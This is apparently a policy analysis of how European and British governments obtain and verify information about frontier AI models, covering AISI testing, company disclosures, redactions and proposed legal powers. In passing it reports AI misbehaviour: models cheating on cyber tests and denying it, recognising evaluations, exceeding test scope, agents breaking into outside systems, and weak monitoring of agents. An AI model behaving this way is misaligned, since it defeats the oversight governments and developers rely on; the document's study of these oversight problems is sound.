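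His blueprint would also raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one* that a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same target in September. If the rest of the world stood still, Europe would have to more than triple its capacity. If the world total grew fivefold by 2030, Europe would need about 15 times its current capacity. The seven gigafactories would "more than double" the EU's AI computing power, which is only a small part of the increase needed. The Commission has promised to review Snabe's recommendations but has not adopted the target.

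### Build, or hire testers?

People who want Europe to build its own large AI models argue that some things can only be learned by doing. They say a team that trains such models and uses its own AI agents for real work will run into the containment and monitoring problems that American developers met in the summer of 2026, and can tell its government about them the same day. An outside tester sees only the finished model. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* proposes a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train frontier-scale models and study their safety.

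The other claim is that a national programme gives a government bargaining power. A government with an acceptable model at home can refuse an American company's terms, and a lab with something to offer can trade findings with other labs. Governments that only buy or test models have to accept what they are given. The think tank The Future Society, as described in The Innovator, warns that access agreements can even make things worse, because governments may become dependent on infrastructure, partnerships or model access offered as a gift.

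The first argument against building a national model is that the government would learn about new abilities late. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in April 2026. A national model exactly a year behind would do so in April 2027. A ministry that relied on its own model would therefore learn about this ability a year after AISI had published the result, and probably after several open-weight models had shown it too. Even reading system cards, which are free, would inform the ministry sooner.

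Building a national model doesn't seem to bring much bargaining power either. The EU has Mistral but waited longer for Mythos 5 than the UK, which has no national model. Google DeepMind's presence in London may have helped the UK a little, but probably less than AISI's usefulness to developers. Europe's bargaining power may also lie outside AI models. The AI Office's experts cited Europe's market, rules and industry, and the September strategy cited the Dutch company ASML, whose machines chipmakers everywhere need.

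*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) considers guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial, and accepts that Europe could get it from foreign companies or by building its own. It concentrates on foreign access because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. The International Center for Law and Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) goes further and argues that Europe should not define sovereignty as leaving the American computing industry, which is the only one that currently supports frontier models. Both papers discuss access for users, but a government's testers need it just as much.

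In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm argues that AI security institutes, which test AI systems, should negotiate their governments' access to American models. These would include an institute that Germany's National Security Council has announced. Grimm opposes the rules that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called for, which would make governments buy European AI, because he thinks officials would end up with worse and more expensive systems.

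A gigafactory would cost about €4.3 billion on average, more than 35 times the £100 million with which AISI started. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a gigafactory would also serve hospitals, universities and companies, and nobody is proposing to build one just to inform ministers. Still, a government could pay for a good testing institute with a small part of its computing budget. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* found awareness of frontier AI uneven across European governments and proposed an even cheaper remedy, a single authoritative report on preparedness written by a strong team under a leader with political weight.

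Unlike builders, testers need somebody else's model, and the June order covered AISI's staff along with every other foreigner. In a long cut-off, an institute would be left with Chinese open-weight models and whatever Europe had trained. That is a good reason to keep some ability to build models as a fallback, though it would not help a government learn about the American frontier sooner.

The two sides also compete for the same few people. The French Council complained that France offers little frontier work in either evaluation or design. Researchers who want to stay good at testing large models need such models to work on, and may leave for California if there are none nearby. A training project the size of the Grand Challenge will probably not be the first to reveal any new capability, but it could help keep these researchers in Europe, where a testing institute might later hire them.

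## How far can a government check what companies tell it?

A government with good testers can check much of what a company says about a model's abilities, but very little of what the company says about its own research. The difference mattered in November 2026, when the UK's AISI warned the prime minister that AI might be getting close to improving itself without human involvement. AISI had tested several of the models concerned, but most of the evidence that they were speeding up research came from the companies using them.

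### The warning to the prime minister

On Saturday 28 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace worried them and what governments should do. He planned to speak to OpenAI's Sam Altman in the following days.

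In their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, described how AI companies use their models to build the next ones. They wrote that the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with no human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes these passages and reports that Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee the day after the directors wrote to him.

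Burnham told the MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, an explainer published the same day, is less alarming. It notes that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

### Who supplied the evidence?

ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, gives its main figures. The table sorts them by origin.

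| Claim | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents' work that an OpenAI researcher directs per working day | Nearly six eight-hour days, up from half a day in early 2026 | OpenAI |
| Research tasks of several hours that OpenAI's agents finish without help | Nearly half | OpenAI |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by AI | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Flagged records of agents' work at Anthropic that a person reads | About 50 of 100,000 | Anthropic's internal data |
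| Speed at which models are improving | About double | METR, from internal data |
| Agents that worked together before the Hugging Face break-in | About 1,200, of which 700 took part in the attack | Mostly OpenAI's investigation |
| Test runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra realised it was in a test | 85% | AISI's tests |
| Known violations that GPT-6.2 Astra missed when monitoring another model | 19%, or 51% if it also saw the other model's reasoning | Tests by AISI or OpenAI |
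| Capabilities could outrun human control | "Highly uncertain" | AISI's judgement |

Only the first five rows relate to self-improvement, and AISI could not have produced any of them by testing a model. Tests could show how fast successive models improve, but not how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research.

The company figures also depend on what the companies chose to count. OpenAI's researchers direct about twelve times as much agent work as they did at the start of the year, but an agent may spend eight hours on something nobody would have asked a person to do. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated a much smaller effect on progress. According to Anthropic's later summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase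 to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If AI accounted for 60% of the increase, for example, Anthropic would have improved its models 1.4 times as fast as before even without AI's help.

The companies could have reasons to mislead a government in either direction. High figures impress investors and support Amodei's public case for slowing down, while low ones make new regulation less likely. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competitors, both report a steep rise, and METR, which had inside access to Anthropic, agrees on the direction. Burnham therefore had good reason to believe that AI was speeding up research, but much less reason to rely on any particular number.

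### What AISI could test for itself

In April Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser". AISI found in its own tests that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier one, as Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses* reports. On 15 April two ministers warned British companies that new models could do work that had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, 2026). AISI had not confirmed everything Anthropic said, but because of its tests the ministers did not have to rely only on the developer's word.

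On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. Both did original security research along the way. AISI had hardened the network, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. AISI cautioned that the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models more access at the start than intended. It still considered the result to support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models.

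Tests are less useful for checking a claim that a model is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities. If a model breaks into a network during a test, the testers know it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have had too little time or poor software. A government can therefore disprove a company's claim that its model cannot do something if the model does it once, but it cannot confirm the claim however many times the model fails.

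AISI can also test how models behave. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested in July cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Testers therefore have to check how a model got a high score before trusting it.

Even careful testers make mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that during AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, but no longer is. AISI and Anthropic both investigated and published their analyses on the same day in October.

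According to the Prime Minister's Office, the Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. AISI can use the share for testing to hire people and build harder networks, but it still can't see a developer's records unless the developer agrees.

### When the model knows it is in a test

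GPT-6.2 Astra recognised 85% of AISI's test runs as tests, although the testers had tried to disguise them. This matters most for tests of behaviour. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, but testers can no longer assume that it does.

Suppose AISI runs 200 disguised tests and the model breaks no rules. By a standard rule of thumb, after n runs without a violation, the true rate is probably (with 95% confidence) no higher than:

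3 / n

With all 200 runs, the limit is 1.5%. If the model recognised 85% of them as tests, only 30 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the limit rises to 10%. AISI would need about 1,300 runs in total to get back to 1.5%. This calculation assumes the 30 runs are typical, but the model may have failed to recognise them because they were the simplest.

A model can also look worse than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it for unsanctioned attacks using Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario. If Astra realised that the targets were fake, it might have attacked them more readily than real ones. The finding is still worrying, because a model might also mistake a real system for a simulation.

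Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Inside the company

The most capable models are often available only to the company's own staff, as Anthropic's was in the summer of 2026. For such models, a government needs someone who can see the developer's data. METR has come closest to this at Anthropic, on terms that varied from one project to the next:

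| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, before its launch in September | Information from Anthropic, with some tests by METR | Could review and edit it |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| Assessment of AI-driven research, November | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

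For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It had more access than AISI, which Anthropic had not given the model at all, but a company that supplies most of the evidence has a lot of influence over the conclusion.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers agreed with this as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also read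 examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So an official in London or Tokyo who read the public report closely would have thought the monitoring was better than it was. Even after the review, the official would have known only that the examples existed and had worried the reviewers.

The public and private versions of the risk report also differed on how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public the effect was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but a reader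 could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

A company can also mislead a government without meaning to. In July, a search turned up three break-ins by Anthropic's models but missed a set of records. The company found a fourth break-in in those records in August, while gathering material for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The company had given its July account in good faith, and it discovered the error partly because an outsider had asked for the files.

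Some failures would never show up in tests of a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not cover its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. AISI could have tested the public model every week without finding this gap. Anthropic disclosed it in its own risk report, which is evidence that the company also publishes unfavorable information about itself.

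Control over the text also did not stop METR from criticising Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the risk was low, but METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by mid-July.

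METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that repeatedly assessing a whole company is much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing each model when it goes on sale. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says they will verify safety practices, report incidents and track three measures: how much research AI does, how well staff oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. That would let outsiders check a figure like the 26% in AISI's letter. How much governments learn will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to tell them.

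### Why the companies hold things back

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its conclusions but not most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to describe and list what was missing, and it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another independent expert might therefore have read it differently.

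On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December (White 2026). She wrote that the redacted material was commercially very sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She also accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

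Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He added that the refusal reinforced concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is stronger. If the risk is that rivals will read the report, giving a few MPs a confidential copy adds little risk, provided they can keep it secure. Anthropic may also fear that other parliaments would then ask for the same, just as the developers feared setting a precedent in 2023 when British officials asked for model weights.

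Companies have other reasons for limiting disclosure. Details of a flaw can help attackers, and publishing tests makes it easier for others to train models to pass them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also withholds information, saying that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive. Parliament has had trouble meeting AISI. Byrne's committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee (2026), complained in September that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. MPs therefore have to trust AISI, which is in a similar position with the companies.

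### Whose definition of safety?

A government could see every document and still be checking a company against the company's own standards. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and then present these decisions as technical ones. She gives three examples:

- In some tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted a refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task.
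- OpenAI released Astra although its written reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard.
- Anthropic did not give AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, and a few days later promised to bring outside evaluators into the company.

The first choice can change a score considerably. If a model completes 60 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 20 and fails 20, it scores 80% if refusals count as successes, as in OpenAI's method, and 60% if they count as failures. OpenAI chose the more cautious method and disclosed it, but a ministry comparing Astra with a competitor's model would need to know which method each company used. The third example is weaker because the White House had asked Anthropic to hold models back from AISI, so the company may not have had a free choice.

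Martino Lena wants the EU AI Office to keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise, and to make developers explain their choice at each one. This would make the choices easier to compare, though the Office would still have to decide which were acceptable. AISI avoids part of the problem by writing its own tests and scoring every company's models the same way. This approach doesn't work for a threshold such as "low risk", which depends on how much risk somebody is willing to accept.

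### Officials who join the companies

People who check the companies, or decide how strictly to check them, sometimes later work for them. In 2026 Anthropic appointed Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, to what MPs called a global lobbying role. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI.

In a letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, told the AI minister that Clifford's holding posts at both ARIA and Anthropic was "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made before it let him keep both posts, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from passing from ARIA to Anthropic. She also asked whether the government would consider any conflict too serious to manage by having the person step aside from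 particular decisions. ARIA doesn't test frontier models for the government, so the appointment didn't give Anthropic a route to AISI's results. But Clifford knows how the government makes decisions about AI, and he now works for a company that those decisions affect.

Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, has also become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official advice on his appointment, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, describes his personal dealings with the company as limited and finds no suggestion that he made any decision in office in the hope of getting the job. It records one meeting, a roundtable with AI executives in May 2023. The following month, Sunak announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give the UK early or priority access to their models.

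A ban on staff moving between government and AI companies would have drawbacks. AISI recruited experienced researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and could not have built its tests as quickly without them. The harder problem is that an official who hopes to join a company later may ask it fewer questions, and no record would show which questions went unasked.

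## Would legal powers obtain more than voluntary cooperation?

With legal powers, foreign governments would probably get more incident reports and internal documents than they do now. The powers would help less with early access to models, because a developer can delay or skip a launch in a country, and because the US government can forbid what a foreign law requires. Support for such powers still grew in Britain during 2026, both before and after the White House asked developers in September to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

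### Britain's minister and his critics

On 8 July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system to MPs (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a statute to obtain models before release, and that the UK was the only one outside the United States to get early access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He credited this access to "state capacity", meaning AISI's skills. He didn't rule out legislation, but argued that ministers should judge any new mechanism by whether it got a better result.

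Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, thought the access was more limited than this suggested. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time with them. Narayan replied that AISI had run a pretty full set of evaluations and offered to send the committee details. But he called the UK's ability to get models "very tenuous" and agreed that it could not stop a release.

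By Narayan's own test, the voluntary system looked worse two months later, when AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. Others had already called for legal powers. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, asked for an AI bill and a single regulator with enforcement powers. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country had an approach fit for purpose.

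*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes the most detailed British case for new powers. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. More information would not solve the last problem. If AISI considers a model dangerous and the developer disagrees, AISI can publish its findings or complain in private, but the developer can still release the model.

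Five of the committee's ten gaps are mainly about information: access to models, independent checks of safety claims, evidence before release, incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers. The other five concern acceptable levels of risk, internal use, the power to halt a model, irreversible releases, and liability. The committee wants to keep voluntary cooperation and add legal powers. It accepts that most leading developers are outside the UK's jurisdiction, which is the main difficulty with its proposal. The government normally replies to such reports within two months, so its reply is due in mid-January 2027.

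### A late clause in the cyber bill

Ministers had meanwhile found a bill they could use, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect essential services, such as energy and hospitals, from cyberattacks. In August it was still unclear whether the bill covered AI. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to its definition of a digital service, mainly to find out whether chatbots already counted, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

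On 12 October, a day after the Telegraph reported that AISI would get unreleased models again, the government promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would explore using the bill to address the risk of AI systems escaping human oversight, and look at how to get near misses reported. The EU's duty to report serious incidents doesn't cover near misses, so a British rule could bring in information that the AI Act doesn't.

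The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Smith's opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), emphasises the powers the clause would give the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make developers test their models, and punish those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* emphasises the aim of understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow.

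Smith is a critic and may have given the clause its broadest reading. But the accounts are compatible, since governments often take a broad power for a modest purpose and set its limits later.

The clause reaches foreign companies through their customers. If a British energy company uses an American model, or builds something on an open-weight one, the developer could count as a critical supplier, according to Smith. This gives the UK a reason to regulate a company in San Francisco, but only if that company supplies someone in Britain. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at launch, so on this reasoning Anthropic would not have been supplying it to anyone in Britain. Fable 5.1, its public version, was on general sale. A power over the product on sale would have got AISI a copy with the filters on, though one that extended to the underlying model might have got it what it wanted.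 An internal agent like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal would be even harder to regulate this way because it has no customers.

Smith also complained that Parliament had little chance to examine the clause, and the dates support this. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the official list of the bill's stages, shows that the Commons passed the bill on 16 June, four months before the government tabled the clause. MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as making its way through Parliament. Regulations and a consultation are due after the bill passes, so the UK will not be using the power soon.

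### Inspectors inside the companies

The EU already has most of the powers that British MPs are asking for, so proposals there are about using or extending them. Some have called for the AI Office to test models' cyber capabilities itself. Article 92 of the AI Act already allows this once a model is on the market, but the Office lacks testers.

Hungary has proposed placing safety teams inside the companies. These teams could in principle see internal models and incident logs, the information that governments find hardest to get and that the AI Act covers least clearly. But most of the relevant staff and records are in California, and European officials cannot enter an American office without permission. The EU would have to make admission a condition of selling models in Europe. The US drug regulator does roughly this with foreign factories. If a factory turns inspectors away, the regulator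 can keep its drugs out of the United States.

Anthropic has said that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. A legal duty to allow this would add most at companies that have made no such offer, or if Anthropic changed its mind. Inspectors would also need to understand the files they obtain, and a European government that can't recruit enough people to test models in Brussels may struggle to find others willing to work in San Francisco.

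### What American state laws give to foreigners

Foreign governments benefit from some American legal requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on it. Officials in any country can read both. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A ministry in Nairobi therefore has slightly more reason to trust OpenAI's framework than a voluntary blog post. Companies may, however, redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

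The more sensitive material goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. It receives reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days and regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. California can share incident reports with the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. Starting in 2027, foreigners will get an anonymised, aggregated annual summary.

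New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and could be the most useful part for foreign readers if the findings are public and detailed.

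The Medicare breach shows how little state incident-reporting rules help foreign governments. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September. A report would have been due by 27 August under California's 15-day deadline, and by 15 August under New York's 72-hour deadline if that law had been in force. But the reports would have gone to the state governments, and nothing in California's law, SB 53, would have required OpenAI or the state to tell Australia. The breach probably didn't qualify under SB 53 anyway, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its own developer can also trigger a report, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

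Whistleblower protection has a similar limit. SB 53 protects certain employees who report concerns about catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, federal authorities or managers at their company. An Anthropic engineer in San Francisco who called AISI instead would need some other source of protection.

A developer now has to describe overlapping risks to California, New York and the EU in different forms. *Scaling Securely*, by the American think tank IAPS, lists a proposal for one reporting standard on internal use that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. A single standard would save companies work and could also help foreign governments. Once a company has written a report on its internal models in a common format, sending a copy to another government, such as Japan's, takes little effort, and refusing is harder to explain.

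### Enforcing a demand from abroad

A government's strongest threat against a foreign developer is to keep its models off the market. Narayan told MPs that the lack of home-grown frontier companies limited what the UK could do. A British ban on the leading models would also hurt British firms, including those trying to fix flaws before attackers find them.

GovAI found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith, who cites this research, blames regulatory friction. But the UK had no law on frontier models, so at least some of its 7% must have other causes, such as privacy rules or commercial priorities. The EU has the AI Act and much other digital regulation, yet its figure is only four percentage points higher. That suggests companies will put up with a lot of paperwork to sell in a large market. They might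 be less willing to accept a duty to hand over an unreleased model with its filters off, particularly in a smaller market.

If a developer has local staff, a government can summon them. A law could criminalise refusals like the one Liam Byrne got from Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. However, local managers often don't have the documents the government wants and can't order headquarters to send them, so punishing the managers may be unfair and ineffective.

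Fines work best against companies with local revenue or property. American courts generally don't enforce fines imposed by foreign governments, so a regulator has to collect from assets or revenue it can reach. The EU can probably collect enough this way. A country where OpenAI has a few thousand subscribers and no office could fine the company but might never collect the money.

Using legal powers could also provoke American retaliation. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. CAISI has instructions to resist some foreign regulation of American technology. A British minister deciding whether to fine an American developer would have to consider tariffs, investment and Washington's ability to restrict the models themselves.

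#### When two laws conflict

Suppose the AI Office orders OpenAI to provide a model for testing, and the US Commerce Department then bars all foreign nationals from it, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. OpenAI could obey the Office and break American export law, which punishes deliberate violations with up to 20 years in prison. It could obey the Commerce Department and face a European fine of up to 3% of its turnover. Or it could switch the model off for everybody, which RUSI says Anthropic did in June to avoid the difficulties of complying. American executives will almost certainly break the foreign law rather than risk prison.

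Lawmakers could exempt a company from disclosure when its home government forbids it. That would be fair to the company, but it would let the US government suspend the disclosure requirement whenever it liked. Without the exemption, the company would be penalized for a decision the US government made, and might leave the market.

Legal powers to demand incident reports are more likely to work in a conflict with Washington than powers to demand access to models. The June order treated use of a model as an export, but a duty to tell Australia that an agent had broken into an Australian server involves no access to the model and gives away little technology. The US government would find it awkward to forbid such a warning to an ally.

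A foreign law could also help when the White House has only asked companies to withhold access. In September it had issued no public order and was relying on the companies to comply voluntarily. If British law had required access, Anthropic could have replied that it had no choice. The White House would then have had to drop the request or issue a formal order against an ally, which is more visible and easier to challenge in court. The request ended within weeks of becoming public, so officials may have wanted to avoid that kind of dispute.

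### Would compulsion end candour?

Supporters of voluntary access argue that a law can make a company hand over a model but can't make it helpful during testing. AISI depends on the company's engineers to set up the right version, turn off the filters and mention when a test is using the wrong settings. A compelled company could hand over a copy as awkward to test as the early version of o1 in 2024 and claim it had complied. It would also send its answers to AISI through lawyers, since anything it admitted could lead to a fine.

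Even the United States does not generally compel access. The Next Web reported in May that CAISI's testing of five developers is voluntary and has no legal basis. An article in Lawfare argues that the companies' own interests may be enough, because no developer wants headlines saying it skipped federal tests shortly before a wave of cyberattacks, so the leading ones might agree to testing two or three weeks before a launch. The argument is weaker for foreign testers. Anthropic got headlines for skipping AISI's tests, but there is no public sign that they hurt the company much, and pleasing the White House probably mattered more to it.

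Developers voluntarily disclosed a lot in the summer of 2026, including Meta, which has signed neither the EU's Code of Practice nor an OECD report. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that Meta disclosed on 6 August that a setup error during outside testing had let one of its models reach the internet and exploit a flaw in another service. But Meta chose when to disclose this and how much detail to give.

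The best evidence so far comes from the EU, and it suggests that legal powers don't destroy voluntary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their break-ins and then answered the AI Office's formal requests. The Office did not send its August questions to providers already in close contact with it. Companies may talk more freely to a regulator when the alternative is a formal demand. But it is early, no company has been fined, and companies may give shorter answers once one is.

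EU law didn't produce full disclosure either, as the missing report on RubyGems shows. ENISA also waited much longer for Mythos 5 than AISI did, even though AISI had no legal powers. But the EU never used its powers to demand Mythos, which weakens the comparison as evidence for voluntary access.

A compromise would be for AISI to keep receiving models by agreement, while a separate regulator could order access if a company refused. American aviation has a similar arrangement, in which pilots report near misses to NASA rather than to the regulator, and the regulator in most cases waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. A developer could tell AISI about an embarrassing test result on comparable terms. The hard case is a result so alarming that AISI feels obliged to pass it on. Companies would want to know in advance what would happen then, and a law could specify it.

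Keeping a legal power in reserve while still relying on voluntary cooperation seems better than either pure compulsion or the present arrangement. The September episode supports having such a power, because AISI lost access despite having done nothing to lose the companies' goodwill. But the relationship was working again within weeks, so the episode is a poor argument for replacing it. The reserve power should probably cover incidents first, where it would burden companies little and the US government has the least reason to interfere.

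### Acting together

A single medium-sized country has little leverage over OpenAI. A group of countries that asked for the same incident report, in the same format and by the same deadline, would have far more, because a developer can skip one market much more easily than ten. A common demand would also make it harder for Washington to punish any one member, as it punished Canada.

The UK hopes to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to reach an international agreement on AI. The business committee has opened a call for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security that year. The G20 is an attractive forum because it includes the United States and China, and only they can easily compel their own developers to disclose what they are building. But their membership also makes agreement harder, because the G20 works by consensus and the US government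 declined even to back the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and a convention would bind only the countries that ratified it.

A modest agreement looks more achievable. Governments could promise to warn one another when an AI agent from their territory breaks into a foreign system, and name an office to receive these warnings. The American and Chinese governments would both want such warnings, and neither would have to reveal what its companies were training. This agreement would have helped Australia more in August 2026 than a right to test OpenAI's models.

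The UK has also offered to share AISI's expertise. This could help countries with few testers more than a treaty would, because they could learn to test released models properly and to recognise gaps in a system card. However, the UK could share its expertise without sharing its results. Telecompaper reported that the government's commitments on the cyber bill would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes. If that limit applied to what the UK learned from AI developers under the bill, France, Canada, Australia and the United States could receive the information, but Japan, India, South Korea and Singapore could not.
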